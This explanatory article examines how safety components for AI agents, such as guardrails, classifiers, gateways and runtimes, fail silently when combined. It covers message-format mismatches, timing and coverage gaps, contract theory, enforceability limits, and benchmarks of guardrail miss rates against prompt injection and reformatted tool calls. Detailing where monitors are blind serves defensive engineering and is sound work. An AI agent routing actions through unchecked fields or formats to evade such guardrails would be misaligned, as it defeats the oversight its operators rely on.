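# Composition failures when safety components from different AI frameworks are combined

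## The parts of a protected agent and what each takes for granted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that look something up, edit a file, send a message or run a command. Developers add safety components to these agents, often from several projects. Each component can work as its makers describe while the combination leaves something unchecked, because the makers made different assumptions about what a message looks like, when an exchange is over, or which component inspects what. These failures often produce no error.

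The agent runtime, which many authors call a harness, is the central component. It calls the model, executes the tools the model requests and returns their results to the model. A guardrail inspects what goes into or comes out of a model or a tool, and can allow it, change it or block it. Many guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a model that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe. A gateway is a proxy between applications and the companies that serve models. It translates between different providers' message formats and may run its own guardrails. Kindo's *Responses API tool use*, a vendor's guide, shows why translation matters with an example in which the developer writes a request in a format designed by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude answers it.

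Developers mix projects mainly because the parts do different jobs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes NeMo Guardrails, a library from NVIDIA, as a source of programmable rules for conversations, and Llama Guard as a classifier for a model's input and output. The survey adds that an agent with tools also needs checks on the arguments and effects of its tool calls. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. A gateway receives the full content of every tool request that passes through it, but an agent can also start a program on its own machine, which may bypass the gateway. Monitoring inside the operating system catches far more of the agent's actions but records none of their content. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that no single control offers both broad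 coverage and full content, and they advise developers to combine tools at different layers.

Some runtimes also rely on outside code for safety. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes the agent-building frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex as offering hook points, where outside code can attach, but no safety checks of their own. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* documents a component that attaches to such a hook and runs NeMo Guardrails inside a LangChain agent.

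### One request through the loop

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains the agent loop with the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The runtime combines the question with the developer's instructions and a list of the available tools, here a single function called `get_weather`, and sends them to the model. The model has no weather data, so instead of answering it returns a tool call, which is a structured request containing the function's name, the argument "Paris" and an identifier. The request has no effect on the outside world until the runtime runs the function. The function returns a tool result, 25 degrees Celsius, and the runtime attaches the identifier so that the model can match the result to the request.

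The runtime then calls the model a second time, sending the question again with the tool call and its result. This time the model produces text and no tool call, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent also resends the conversation so far with each request, so requests grow with every step.

| Step | Message in simplified form | Where a check could sit |
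|---|---|---|
| 1. User message | Text: "What is the weather in Paris?" | On the text, before the runtime calls the model |
| 2. First model call | Instructions, tool list, user message | On the whole request, for example in a gateway |
| 3. Tool call | Name: `get_weather`; location: Paris; identifier: 1 | On the name and arguments, before the function runs |
| 4. Tool result | Identifier: 1; temperature: 25; unit: C | On the result, before the model receives it |
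| 5. Second model call | Everything from steps 1 to 4 | On the whole request, or only on what is new |
| 6. Final answer | Text: "The weather in Paris today is 25C." | On the text, before the user receives it |

Researchers have designed checks for most of these places. The guardrail in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and the agent's responses. It also intercepts tool registrations, which happen when a tool is added to the list, sometimes before any user has asked anything. NVIDIA's component runs before and after each model call, so it would run four times on the Paris question, which takes two model calls.

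### Format, timing, coverage and signals

A check at any of these points depends on facts about the surrounding parts that its developers usually have to assume. These assumptions fall into four groups.

The first assumption is about format, because a check has to find the content before it can judge it. OpenAI alone documents two formats for the tool result in step 4, Chat Completions and the newer Responses. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result is inside a message with the role `user`, which also marks what the person typed. *Agent loop*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, describes the same arrangement with different field names. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools, defines another format in *Tools* (2026), part of its specification.

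| Format | What marks the tool result | Where its content sits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | A message with the role `tool` | `content` |
| OpenAI, Responses | An item of the type `function_call_output` | `output` |
| Anthropic | A `tool_result` block in a message with the role `user` | `content` of the block |
| Strands Agents | A `toolResult` object in a message with the role `user` | `content` of the object |
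| Model Context Protocol | The response to a `tools/call` request | `content`, `structuredContent` or both |

Code that searches for the role `tool` will find the Paris temperature only in the table's Chat Completions entry. Code that treats every `user` message as the person's own words will attribute a function's output to the person when it reads the Anthropic format. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a tool which returns structured data in one field also return the same data as text in another. In one of the specification's examples, the text gives the names and email addresses of two users, while the structured field also holds their ID numbers, so a check on the text alone would miss the ID numbers.

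The second heading is timing, where even the basic unit, the turn, varies. For Bolin, a turn is one exchange with the user, from the user's input to the agent's final message, and it may contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *Agent loop* defines a turn as one pass through the loop, and in its example, a request to fix failing tests takes four turns. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot coding agent, also treats a turn as a single model call and its consequences. The Paris question is therefore one turn by Bolin's count and two by the others. A check configured to run "once per turn" can behave quite differently in two runtimes, even though each follows its own documentation.

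The timing of a guardrail affects both the agent's speed and what the guardrail can prevent. The guardrail in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs just before the final reply, because long tasks often involve dozens or hundreds of sequential tool calls and checking each one would make the agent noticeably slower. In a task with 100 sequential tool calls, the runtime calls the model 101 times. A guardrail before every model call therefore runs 101 times, while one before the final reply runs once, after all 100 tool calls have finished. The difference hardly matters for a weather lookup. If the tool sends email, however, a check before the reply can still stop the agent's closing message but not the emails, which have already been sent.

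Coverage is the share of the content or actions passing through a system that a given check inspects. Developers rarely aim for full coverage because they count on other parts to inspect the rest. For example, the Model Context Protocol specification requires a server, the program that offers the tools, to sanitize their outputs, and recommends that a client, the program on the agent's side, validate the results. A server author could take "sanitize" to mean removing malformed data, while a client author could take it to mean removing hostile instructions and so skip validation. Both readings are defensible, but neither program would then check for hostile instructions.

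The word "input" can cause the same confusion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts tool results and stored memories among an agent's inputs, and tool calls among its outputs. A developer who has worked mainly on chatbots would probably expect an "input guardrail" to read only what the user types. A plain list of what a component receives makes this clear, and *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides one for its tool-call checker. The checker receives the user's original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed call, the tool's definition and notes on its effects. It does not receive the model's reasoning or the text of any skills, which are instructions that the agent retrieves for particular tasks. A developer who adds this checker to an agent can tell from the list that something else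 has to inspect the skills.

The last heading, signals, covers what a check returns to the runtime. The checker just described returns one of two verdicts, allow or block. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) return pass, block, or corrective feedback for the agent. Yang's AgentTrust has four verdicts: allow and warn let the action proceed, block stops it, and review refers it to a human or to a second policy. If someone connects a guardrail with these four verdicts to a runtime that stops only on "block", an action that should have waited for a human will run.

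Even "block" means different things in different systems. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* it ends the agent's run. In Anthropic's agent software, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach. *GuardianAgentBench* lets the agent retry and alerts a human once the retries run out. So a developer who expects a block to end the task may find the agent still working on it.

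Errors and empty inputs are harder to interpret than verdicts. Under the Model Context Protocol, a request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which is a separate kind of message, whereas a tool that fails while running returns an ordinary result with an error flag. A check that skips results with an error flag also skips any text in them. Anthropic reasonably accepts tool results with no content, since some functions have nothing to report. But a guardrail that receives an empty string cannot determine from the string alone whether the tool returned nothing or an earlier component put the text in another field. Labeling the string "safe" is misleading in the second case.

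A check may also be unable to run, for instance because the classifier's server is down. A system that fails open then lets the content through, and one that fails closed blocks it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw because, after an error, the product falls back to a less secure state than others available to it. The entry attributes the flaw to a wish to "fail functional", that is, to keep the product running and support costs low, and warns that administrators may get a false sense of security. The wish is reasonable because an agent that fails closed stops work whenever its classifier does. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* nevertheless fails closed on invalid responses, errors and timeouts, while Yang takes a middle course in which an exception or an unreachable judge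 leads to review. Either policy takes effect only if some component detects the failure, and the software detects none when a check runs without error on an empty string.

### What counts as a composition failure

In a composition failure, each part behaves as its makers designed or documented it, but the assembled system does not do what its builder expected. Software engineers have long studied the general problem, which they call architectural mismatch. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents, where implementations interpret the same messages differently and exploitable gaps open when one component violates another's assumptions. The guidance also warns of implicit trust, in which one agent accepts another's output as valid without verifying it.

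In an invented example, the builder of the Paris agent uses Chat Completions throughout, with a guardrail that inspects every message with the role `tool`. Later the builder wants to use an Anthropic model and inserts a gateway between the runtime and the guardrail. The gateway correctly rewrites the tool result as a block inside a `user` message. The guardrail finds no message with the role `tool`, so it inspects nothing, and the user still gets the right temperature. This is a silent failure, because the system raises no error and appears to work, as it would even if the tool result had contained something dangerous.

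In an ordinary classifier error, by contrast, the classifier receives the complete text in a form its developers prepared it for, but labels it wrongly. The error is a miss if unsafe content passes and a false alarm if safe content is blocked. Toyoda and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that "checked" means only that an action went through the point where the control operates, not that the control decided correctly. A better classifier would reduce these errors but would not help the Paris agent, because the text never appeared in a place that its guardrail checks.

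A bug inside one part is not a composition failure either. If a guardrail is documented as inspecting tool results but its code drops some of them, the guardrail doesn't work as documented, and its maintainers could in principle find the fault by testing it alone. A deliberate attack is different because someone shapes the content to get it past a check, often by provoking a miss. A composition failure can occur without an attacker, though an attacker may well exploit one.

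These categories can be hard to tell apart. If a developer passes raw tool output to a classifier trained on conversations and the classifier misses something, that is a composition failure, even though it looks like a classifier error, because the decision to send the classifier that input caused the miss. When an attacker exploits a gap between two parts, the gap is a composition failure and exploiting it is an attack. If a part's intended behaviour is undocumented, nobody outside the project can be sure whether it behaved as designed, so classifying the failure becomes a matter of judgement.

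Bugs in an adapter, the code that joins two parts, also count as composition failures. An adapter is itself a part, but it exists only to reconcile the assumptions of the two parts it joins, and testing either of those parts alone would not reveal the bug.

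## What software theory says about combining parts that work alone

The term "architectural mismatch" comes from a project at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. A team there was building Aesop, a program that generates design tools for software architects, and hoped to make most of it from existing parts. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes the four parts the team chose: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools, and a mechanism that lets one program call procedures in another. All four used C or C++, came with source code and had been used in many earlier projects. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. The first prototype initially took several minutes to save a diagram of about 20 objects.

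Garlan and colleagues trace virtually all of this to conflicting assumptions among the parts. One of the worst conflicts concerned the event loop, the code that waits for events and calls the routines that handle them. Three of the four parts had their own event loop, each designed to hold the main thread of control and incompatible with the other two. The team had to reverse-engineer the graphical toolkit's loop and change it to look for broadcast events as well, and never found time to adapt the third loop.

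The message protocols clashed too. The broadcasting mechanism, Hewlett-Packard's SoftBench, treated a request and its reply as separate events, so a tool that sent a request could not simply wait for the reply. SoftBench would immediately deliver any other message that arrived first, so tools that should have been simple, sequential programs had to handle several things at once. The team ended up sending its database traffic through the procedure-call mechanism instead. The database locked data against simultaneous access because its makers had assumed that tools work independently. Aesop's tools were supposed to cooperate, and the locks would have made them block each other.

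The 1995 article describes the parts' creators as "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious", and Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, says that they made good-faith efforts to document their work. But the article also complains that makers never document assumptions of this kind, partly because engineers lack the vocabulary. Both accounts can be true, because someone who writes and tests an event loop in a program with no other event loop has little reason to document that there must be only one.

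### From event loops to guardrails

Garlan and colleagues sort the conflicting assumptions into four classes. The first covers the components, including which of them controls the order of events and what form the data take. The second covers the connectors, the protocols and data that pass between components. The third covers the global structure, which components exist and which of them communicate. The fourth covers the construction process, the order in which developers build and combine the components. Most of this classification fits the four assumptions about agents (format, timing, coverage and signals) quite well.

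| Assumption in an agent | Nearest idea in the 1995 article | What happened in Aesop |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Data models of components and connectors | One mechanism carried text and another carried C data structures, so the team had to write translation code |
| Timing | Control model | Three parts each ran their own event loop |
| Coverage | Global structure | The database's makers assumed that tools never worked together |
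| Signals | Protocols | A reply could arrive after unrelated messages |

The match is loosest for signals, because the trouble in Aesop was the order of messages, while the trouble with guardrails is more often what a verdict means. The construction process has no direct counterpart among the four, though the closest thing in an agent is probably the order in which a developer installs guardrails. If one guardrail removes personal data before the next one checks for it, the second will never raise an alert.

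Mismatches between safety components can be harder to notice than those in Aesop, where the tools were slow, the build broke, and the parts would not run together until someone changed them. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 2009), the same team's second article on the subject, recommended early prototypes because developers can observe mismatch fairly easily in a functioning system. That advice works less well for safety components. The Paris agent with the badly placed gateway runs normally, and a prototype would reveal the problem only if someone fed it content that the guardrail ought to stop.

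The 2009 article reports progress in preventing, detecting and repairing mismatch through means such as common standards and adapters, but its authors expected the problem to last "for some time to come". They also named two newer difficulties, both common with agents: how far components should trust each other, and systems whose makeup changes while they run. Shaw gives a recent example from semiconductor manufacturing. An engineer changed some data that his component collected for internal use, and other teams complained because they had quietly come to depend on it. Even fixing a bug could cause harm if those teams had already compensated for it. Similarly, if a guardrail's developers had worked around an error in a gateway's translation, the gateway's maintainers could break the guardrail by fixing that error.

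### Contracts and their assumptions

Computer scientists have a standard way to write down such dependencies, called an assume-guarantee contract. It pairs an assumption A about what a part's surroundings provide with a guarantee G about what the part then delivers. The contract has the form "if A, then G", so when A is false, the part can do anything without breaking it.

To check a chain of parts, a developer proceeds in three steps:

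1. Write down A and G for every part.
2. For each A, find the supplier, which may be another part's G or some fact about the outside world.
3. Confirm that what the supplier provides really implies A, in the arrangement that will actually run.

The chain is sound only if every assumption has a supplier. The Paris agent in its original form passes this test.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
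| Runtime | The tool returns a result | Requests follow Chat Completions, with every tool result in a message with the role `tool` |
| Guardrail | Every tool result is in a message with the role `tool` | No tool result that the classifier labels unsafe reaches the model |

The runtime's guarantee includes exactly what the guardrail's developers assumed, so the guardrail's guarantee holds.

Now the builder inserts the gateway between the runtime and the guardrail. The gateway's contract is also reasonable: if a request follows Chat Completions, the gateway forwards the same content in Anthropic's format. The runtime's requests meet that condition, but the gateway's output puts tool results in `user` messages, so the guardrail's assumption is no longer met. All three contracts still hold, the guardrail's only because its condition is false, so testing each part alone would find no fault. Moving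 the guardrail ahead of the gateway would repair the chain, as would using a guardrail that can read both formats.

Automatic type checks would probably not have caught this, because a `user` message is valid in either format. Kiniry argues in *Semantic Component Composition* that components depend on "conceptual contracts" that cover much more than declared types, including how components represent data and what an operation means. A contract like those in the table helps only if someone thinks to write down the relevant assumption, and the Aesop team's experience suggests that people often don't.

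Contracts need extra care when they depend on each other in a loop. Suppose a tool server's developers promise clean data as long as the agent sends clean requests, and the agent's developers promise clean requests as long as the server delivers clean data. If both sides misbehave, both contracts still hold, because each promise applies only if the other is kept. Matching each assumption to a promise is therefore not enough. Something outside the loop has to make it start correctly, such as a check on the first request that does not depend on the server.

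### Are three layers structurally required?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, want to build agent safety on contracts of this kind, with probabilities attached. Their design has three layers, and each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. In their main example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and leave anyone who is resting alone. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's intent and with policy, before the robot has observed anything. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is going on. The third monitors the robot's movement, limits the force of its arm and stops the robot for people in the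 corridor.

The probability that the whole system is safe is then the chance that the first guarantee holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, times the chance that the third holds given both. With the position paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. A developer who knows only how often each layer works on its own (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92) can conclude only that the probability is at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

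These two formulas are correct, but the worked example contains mistakes. It gives 0.830 as a lower bound, which is higher than the 0.826 it gives as the exact value. The formula behind the 0.830 gives an upper bound, because it adds back the overlap between pairs of failures and ignores cases in which all three layers fail together. The example also gives two supposedly exact values for the same system, 0.826 and 0.857, so its inputs must contradict each other. The argument for three layers does not depend on these numbers.

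That argument is about when information becomes available. The user's instructions exist before the robot looks around, the state of the building is known only once it has looked, and its path exists only while it moves. A check cannot certify information that is not yet available, so Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three independently certified stages either leaves something unchecked or actually contains three stages. The premise is sound, and it also applies to agents without bodies. For example, no check that runs before the weather tool can certify what the tool will return.

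The conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. A single guardrail that checks the plan, then the sensor data, then the movement counts as having "reconstructed" the three layers, so no working one-component design could be a counterexample. The remaining claim is about how many times a system must check, and one product could do all the checking. The position paper replies that hidden stages are harder to audit and certify, which is a good reason to prefer visible stages but does not make them structurally necessary.

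The separation between the first two layers also depends heavily on how the requirements are worded. One requires a system to check intent using only information available before it observes the world. The stated reason is that physical actions are often irreversible, but that only supports checking before the robot acts. A robot could observe its surroundings, check them and the policy together, and then make its first move. The best reply on behalf of Bensalem and colleagues is that observing is sometimes itself an action. If an agent opens a patient's file to find out whether it is allowed to, the check itself can violate the patient's privacy.

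The argument supports a check at each stage where something new arrives, which comes to three for one kind of robot. The third layer covers collisions, force and speed, which do not apply to an agent that edits code or sends email. That agent receives new information each time a tool returns a result, so by the same reasoning a task with 100 sequential tool calls would need at least 100 checks after the first.

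For composition failures, the framework's more serious limitation is that it assumes each guarantee implies the next assumption. It then calculates how often the guarantees hold, but in the Paris agent the implication failed. The calculation would also need the conditional probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to estimate these for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another. Changing the model would require estimating them again.

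### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Contracts account for failures caused by an unmet assumption. In the 1980s, confidentiality researchers found a more troubling case, in which the combined system leaks information even though every part is secure and every assumption holds.

Noninterference means, roughly, that people without clearance cannot infer anything about confidential inputs from what they are allowed to see. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such properties survive when two systems that each have them are connected. In general they do not. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference does survive if the connection contains no feedback, meaning that nothing the second system sends can reach the first.

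An invented example shows how feedback can make two secure machines insecure when they are combined. Machines A and B handle confidential messages. At closing time, each publishes only whether the number of messages it sent and received that day was odd or even. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages, which outsiders cannot see. Because of the dummies, an outsider cannot use the published result to learn anything about how many real messages a machine received, so each machine is secure by itself.

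Now someone connects A and B so that each sends its dummies to the other. Every dummy adds one to both totals, since one machine sends it and the other receives it. If A sends three and B sends two, both machines count five and publish "odd". If one real message then reaches A from outside, A counts six and publishes "even" while B still publishes "odd". An outsider who sees the two disagree knows that a confidential message arrived. Both machines still work as designed, but the dummies no longer hide anything because both totals include the same ones. If B's dummies went elsewhere instead, B's total would still include a random number of dummies that A's did not, and comparing the two would reveal nothing.

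Most guardrails enforce rules such as "never email personal data to an unapproved address", which computer scientists call safety properties. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2021) explains a safety property as a statement that nothing bad ever happens, where any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Examining one run is therefore enough to identify a violation. Noninterference, however, concerns sets of possible runs, because it depends on whether the public output would have looked the same if the secret had been different. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* (McLean, 1996) places this family of properties outside the usual framework of safety properties and their counterparts, which say that something good eventually happens.

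So the classical result does not show that two guardrails against dangerous commands will undermine each other. If one inspects every command and blocks all the dangerous ones, adding a second that can only block more will not let any through. The result matters when the aim is secrecy, for instance in an agent that reads private files and posts in public. Two messages may each pass a check for confidential content and still reveal a secret when read together. Even a refusal can reveal something if an outsider can see it and guess the reason.

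An agent loop also contains a lot of feedback, because tool results and refusals return to the model and affect what it does next. The theorem's guarantee for connections without feedback therefore doesn't apply to most agents. However, Zakinthinos and Lee also give a way to connect systems that preserves noninterference despite feedback, and *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a confidentiality property called restrictiveness that is preserved under composition. Developers have to choose such a property deliberately and build for it.

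### What a runtime check can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies guardrails could enforce even if they worked perfectly. The paper studies gates, which are guardrails that receive each proposed action before it happens and must decide on it immediately. To enforce a policy, a gate must prevent every violation and never block or alter anything in a run that would have complied.

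The main theorem states exactly when this is possible. Given correct answers to the questions that a policy depends on, a gate can enforce the policy if and only if:

- the policy is a safety property, so that every violation happens at some definite step, and
- the gate's rules and memory are sufficient to recognize, at every step, whether the history so far is still acceptable.

The theorem does not cover policies that no run could satisfy. One direction of the proof is simple. A gate that can recognize acceptable histories blocks any action that would make the history unacceptable.

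Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate can enforce "Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient per day" by keeping a running total. It can also enforce "Send nothing after the user revokes access." It cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," because when the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has no way to determine whether a confirmation will come. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run that would have complied. If it allows the payment and no confirmation arrives, the money has already been sent. A developer could instead forbid a second payment until the first is confirmed, which a gate can enforce.

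The theorem applies only "given correct answers," and a real system may not supply them. Only a fallible classifier can judge whether an email contains personal data. Even the daily limit depends on how the parts fit together, because the running total is right only if every transfer passes through the gate. If the assistant can also pay through a second tool that bypasses the gate, the gate will still enforce the limit, but on the wrong total. In that case the theorem does not apply to the system that the developer built, although it remains true.

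A second theorem does not assume correct answers. Any classifier trades misses against false alarms, since a stricter threshold reduces one and increases the other. Ray proves that the information available to the check limits how good this trade-off can be, and that no rule or combination of classifiers using the same information can exceed that limit. Real classifiers usually fall short of it, so adding a second classifier that reads the same text may well help. But if the text is missing from the field that all the classifiers read, voting among them cannot recover it. Exceeding the limit requires more information, which in an assembled agent may just mean reading another field.

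Both results treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but in practice a refusal changes what the agent proposes next. Ray shows that two systems can look identical without a gate and have equally accurate classifiers, yet need different amounts of blocking once a gate is added. An experiment confirmed the effect. In 389 paired runs with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. The gate was clearly worth having, but the five cases show that a developer cannot calculate the safety of the combination from separate tests of the agent and the classifier.

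A rule that never blocks anything is a plausible sign of a skipped check, so it would be useful to have a tool that reads a set of rules and reports whether they could ever block anything. Ray proves that no such tool can work in every case for policy languages with two counters that can go down as well as up. One can exist for a more limited language that still covers spending limits and revoked access, but it would examine only the rules, and the Paris agent's rules were not at fault.

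### The arithmetic of coverage

Simple arithmetic shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. The figures here are an illustration and do not come from measurements. Suppose a check misses 10% of the unsafe content that it sees, but sees only 60% of the unsafe content in the system. Out of 1,000 unsafe items it sees 600 and misses 60 of them, while the other 400 pass without any inspection. In total 460 get through, or 46%. If c is the share of unsafe content that the check sees and m is the share of this that it misses, then

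overall miss rate = (1 − c) + c × m = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The overall rate is 46%, but a developer who has read only the classifier's test results would expect 10%. Replacing the classifier with a perfect one would reduce the rate to 40%, while running the mediocre one on everything would reduce it to 10%.

Now add a second check that also misses 10% of what it sees, with errors independent of the first. If it has the same blind spot, it catches 54 of the 60 items that the first check saw and missed, and none of the other 400:

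(1 − c) + c × m₁ × m₂ = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.406.

If the second check sees everything, it also catches 360 of the 400 items that the first never saw:

(1 − c) × m₂ + c × m₁ × m₂ = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.046.

The same method works for any number of checks. Unsafe content falls into groups according to which checks cover it. Each group's miss rate is the product of those checks' miss rates within the group, and the overall miss rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size. If no check covers a group, everything in it passes, so its miss rate is 1.

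Assuming that the checks fail independently is optimistic. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading language models share much of their training data, so classifiers built on them may well miss the same things. Ray gives limits that hold however the errors are related. Two checks that each miss 10% of the same content will together miss between 0% and 10% of it. In the example, the overall miss rate is therefore between 40% and 46% when the checks share a blind spot, and between 4% and 10% when the second check has full coverage. Even in the worst case, a second check with full coverage leaves far less content missed than the best possible second check with the same gap.

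More checking also means more false alarms, because a safe item gets through only if every check that receives it passes it. Suppose each check wrongly blocks 5% of the safe content it receives, again with independent errors, and the first check receives 60% of the safe content as well. If two checks receive the same safe item, the probability that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%.

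| Arrangement | Unsafe content that passes | Safe content blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check, sees 60% | 46% | 3% |
| Two checks, both see the same 60% | 40.6% | 5.85% |
| Two checks, the second sees everything | 4.6% | 7.85% |

In this example, adding a second check with the same blind spot nearly doubles the false alarms and has very little benefit. Full coverage raises the false alarm rate by another two percentage points but removes most of the misses.

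False alarms also add up over a task. Suppose a guardrail runs before each of the 101 model calls in a long task and has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking each call, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 64%. Developers therefore have a reason to check less often or to exempt some kinds of content, but each exemption lowers coverage. Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on what the exempted content might contain.

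The 60% in these calculations is an invented number, and theory cannot supply the real one. A contract can show that a particular combination is unsound, and Ray's theorems establish limits on what any gate can do, but neither shows how many working agents contain a guardrail that reads the wrong field. The evidence from software engineering does not provide that number either. Aesop was a single project, which its builders wrote about because it had gone wrong, and the 2009 article and Shaw's keynote report that mismatch persists but do not count cases. Estimating how often it happens would require examining real systems and their failures.

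## Experiments on guardrails given input they were not built for

Researchers usually test a guardrail on examples in one format and about one family of harms. An assembled agent may give it other input, such as a shell command instead of a structured tool call, or a question with five retrieved documents attached. Several experiments measure how much this changes the guardrail's verdicts. The most useful ones for studying composition failures keep the guardrail and the content the same and vary only something set by a neighboring component, so any change in the verdicts must come from how the components are combined. If the content changes too, lower accuracy may mean only that the guardrail is weak on the new content.

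### Llama Guard on three test sets

Besides proving limits on gates, Ray tested Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used classifier, on two sets of examples. The first is a curated set of 60 tool calls written as text, some of which break rules on things like personal data and payments. Llama Guard flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe calls. The second set comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while facing prompt injection, which is text hidden in tool results to redirect them. Ray used the wording of 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 injected instructions. Llama Guard flagged only 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate tasks.

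The drop from 85% to 54% shows that the classifier is weak on one kind of violation, partly because it lacked information. It does not isolate a mismatch between parts, because the two sets differ in several ways at once. They contain different harms, and the first is written as tool calls while the second is written as plain instructions. If the tool-call format were the problem, a classifier of ordinary prompts and responses should have done worse on the first set. Ray's explanation is that categories of harmful content only partly match the rules an agent has to follow. Some injected instructions also contain nothing harmful in themselves. "Send 50 euros to this account" is an ordinary request from the user but an attack if it comes from a web page, and the classifier received only the instruction, not its source. The sample is also small, with 54% representing 19 of 35 cases, so the true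 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

Llama Guard did far worse on structured records of whole tasks. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected traces of runs in which five models had used tools correctly, then used code to insert one fault into each trace. The faults included a hidden instruction in a tool's description, a secret key sent to a weather tool, and a call to a tool that does not exist. The team sampled 90 traces for each of 12 kinds of fault. They tested 7 specialized guardrails and 13 general-purpose models prompted to act as guardrails.

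In the basic test, which asked only for a verdict of safe or unsafe, Llama Guard 3 8B correctly labeled 97.5% of the faultless traces. It caught every trace with one kind of fault and 35% of those with another, but at most about 6% of each of the other ten kinds. Its average detection rate over the twelve kinds was 13.6%. The paper's summary figure is 19.2%, apparently because it includes the faultless traces.

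*TraceSafe* claims that guardrails struggle with structured traces. Across the models, accuracy on the traces correlated strongly (0.79) with scores on tests of handling structured data, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The correlation is suggestive, but it comes from comparing different models, not from changing the format for one model. Many of the faults in the traces are also structural errors, such as a missing data type or an outdated version of a tool. Skill with structured data would naturally help a model find these, and Llama Guard was not designed to look for them.

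Chen and colleagues also write that general-purpose models consistently outperformed the specialized guardrails, but this is hard to see in the basic test. GPT-5 mini caught 92% of the faulty traces but also flagged 83% of the faultless ones. Each model's average accuracy across the two kinds of trace, weighted equally, is between about 49% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Changing the question made a much bigger difference for some models. When the prompt asked for one of a few broad categories of fault, Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged 16% of the faultless traces, compared with 86% in the basic test, and it still classified about 83% of the faulty ones correctly. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved. The model and the traces were the same in both tests, so Qwen's improvement must come from the prompt and the answer format. Whoever connects a general-purpose model to an agent usually chooses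 both. This comparison is better evidence about how parts fit together than the correlation is.

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 15%, 46% and 86% of the violations in three test sets. Because a classifier's miss rate can vary this much between test sets, a developer who takes the rate for a coverage calculation from a published benchmark may be using the wrong number, even if coverage is complete.

### The same action in another format

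Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, changed only the format of the tool calls. They took 1,938 agent steps from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which many of the user's requests are themselves malicious. Each step has a request, a history, a proposed tool call and a label. A program rewrote each call in other forms. In the Paris example, the call to `get_weather` would become a call to a general tool named `execute_bash`, whose single argument is the text `get_weather --location Paris`. Coding agents send most of their actions through general tools like this. The program also parsed every rewritten call and confirmed that it still contained the same tool and arguments, so the original label still applied.

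Verdicts can change for trivial reasons, so the experiment included two controls. One added a trailing space to the action, and the other added the definition of a general tool to the tool list without changing the action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted only verdict changes beyond those in the matching control. Their main results cover ten models, five of them specialized guardrails for agents. The table gives approximate results for seven of the ten on the AgentDojo steps.

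| Guardrail | False alarms, structured call | False alarms, shell command | Misses, structured call | Misses, shell command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8% | 29% | 12% | 5% |
| AgentDoG | 63% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | 67% | 9% | 3% |
| Safiron | 16% | 63% | 69% | 34% |
| StepGuard | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

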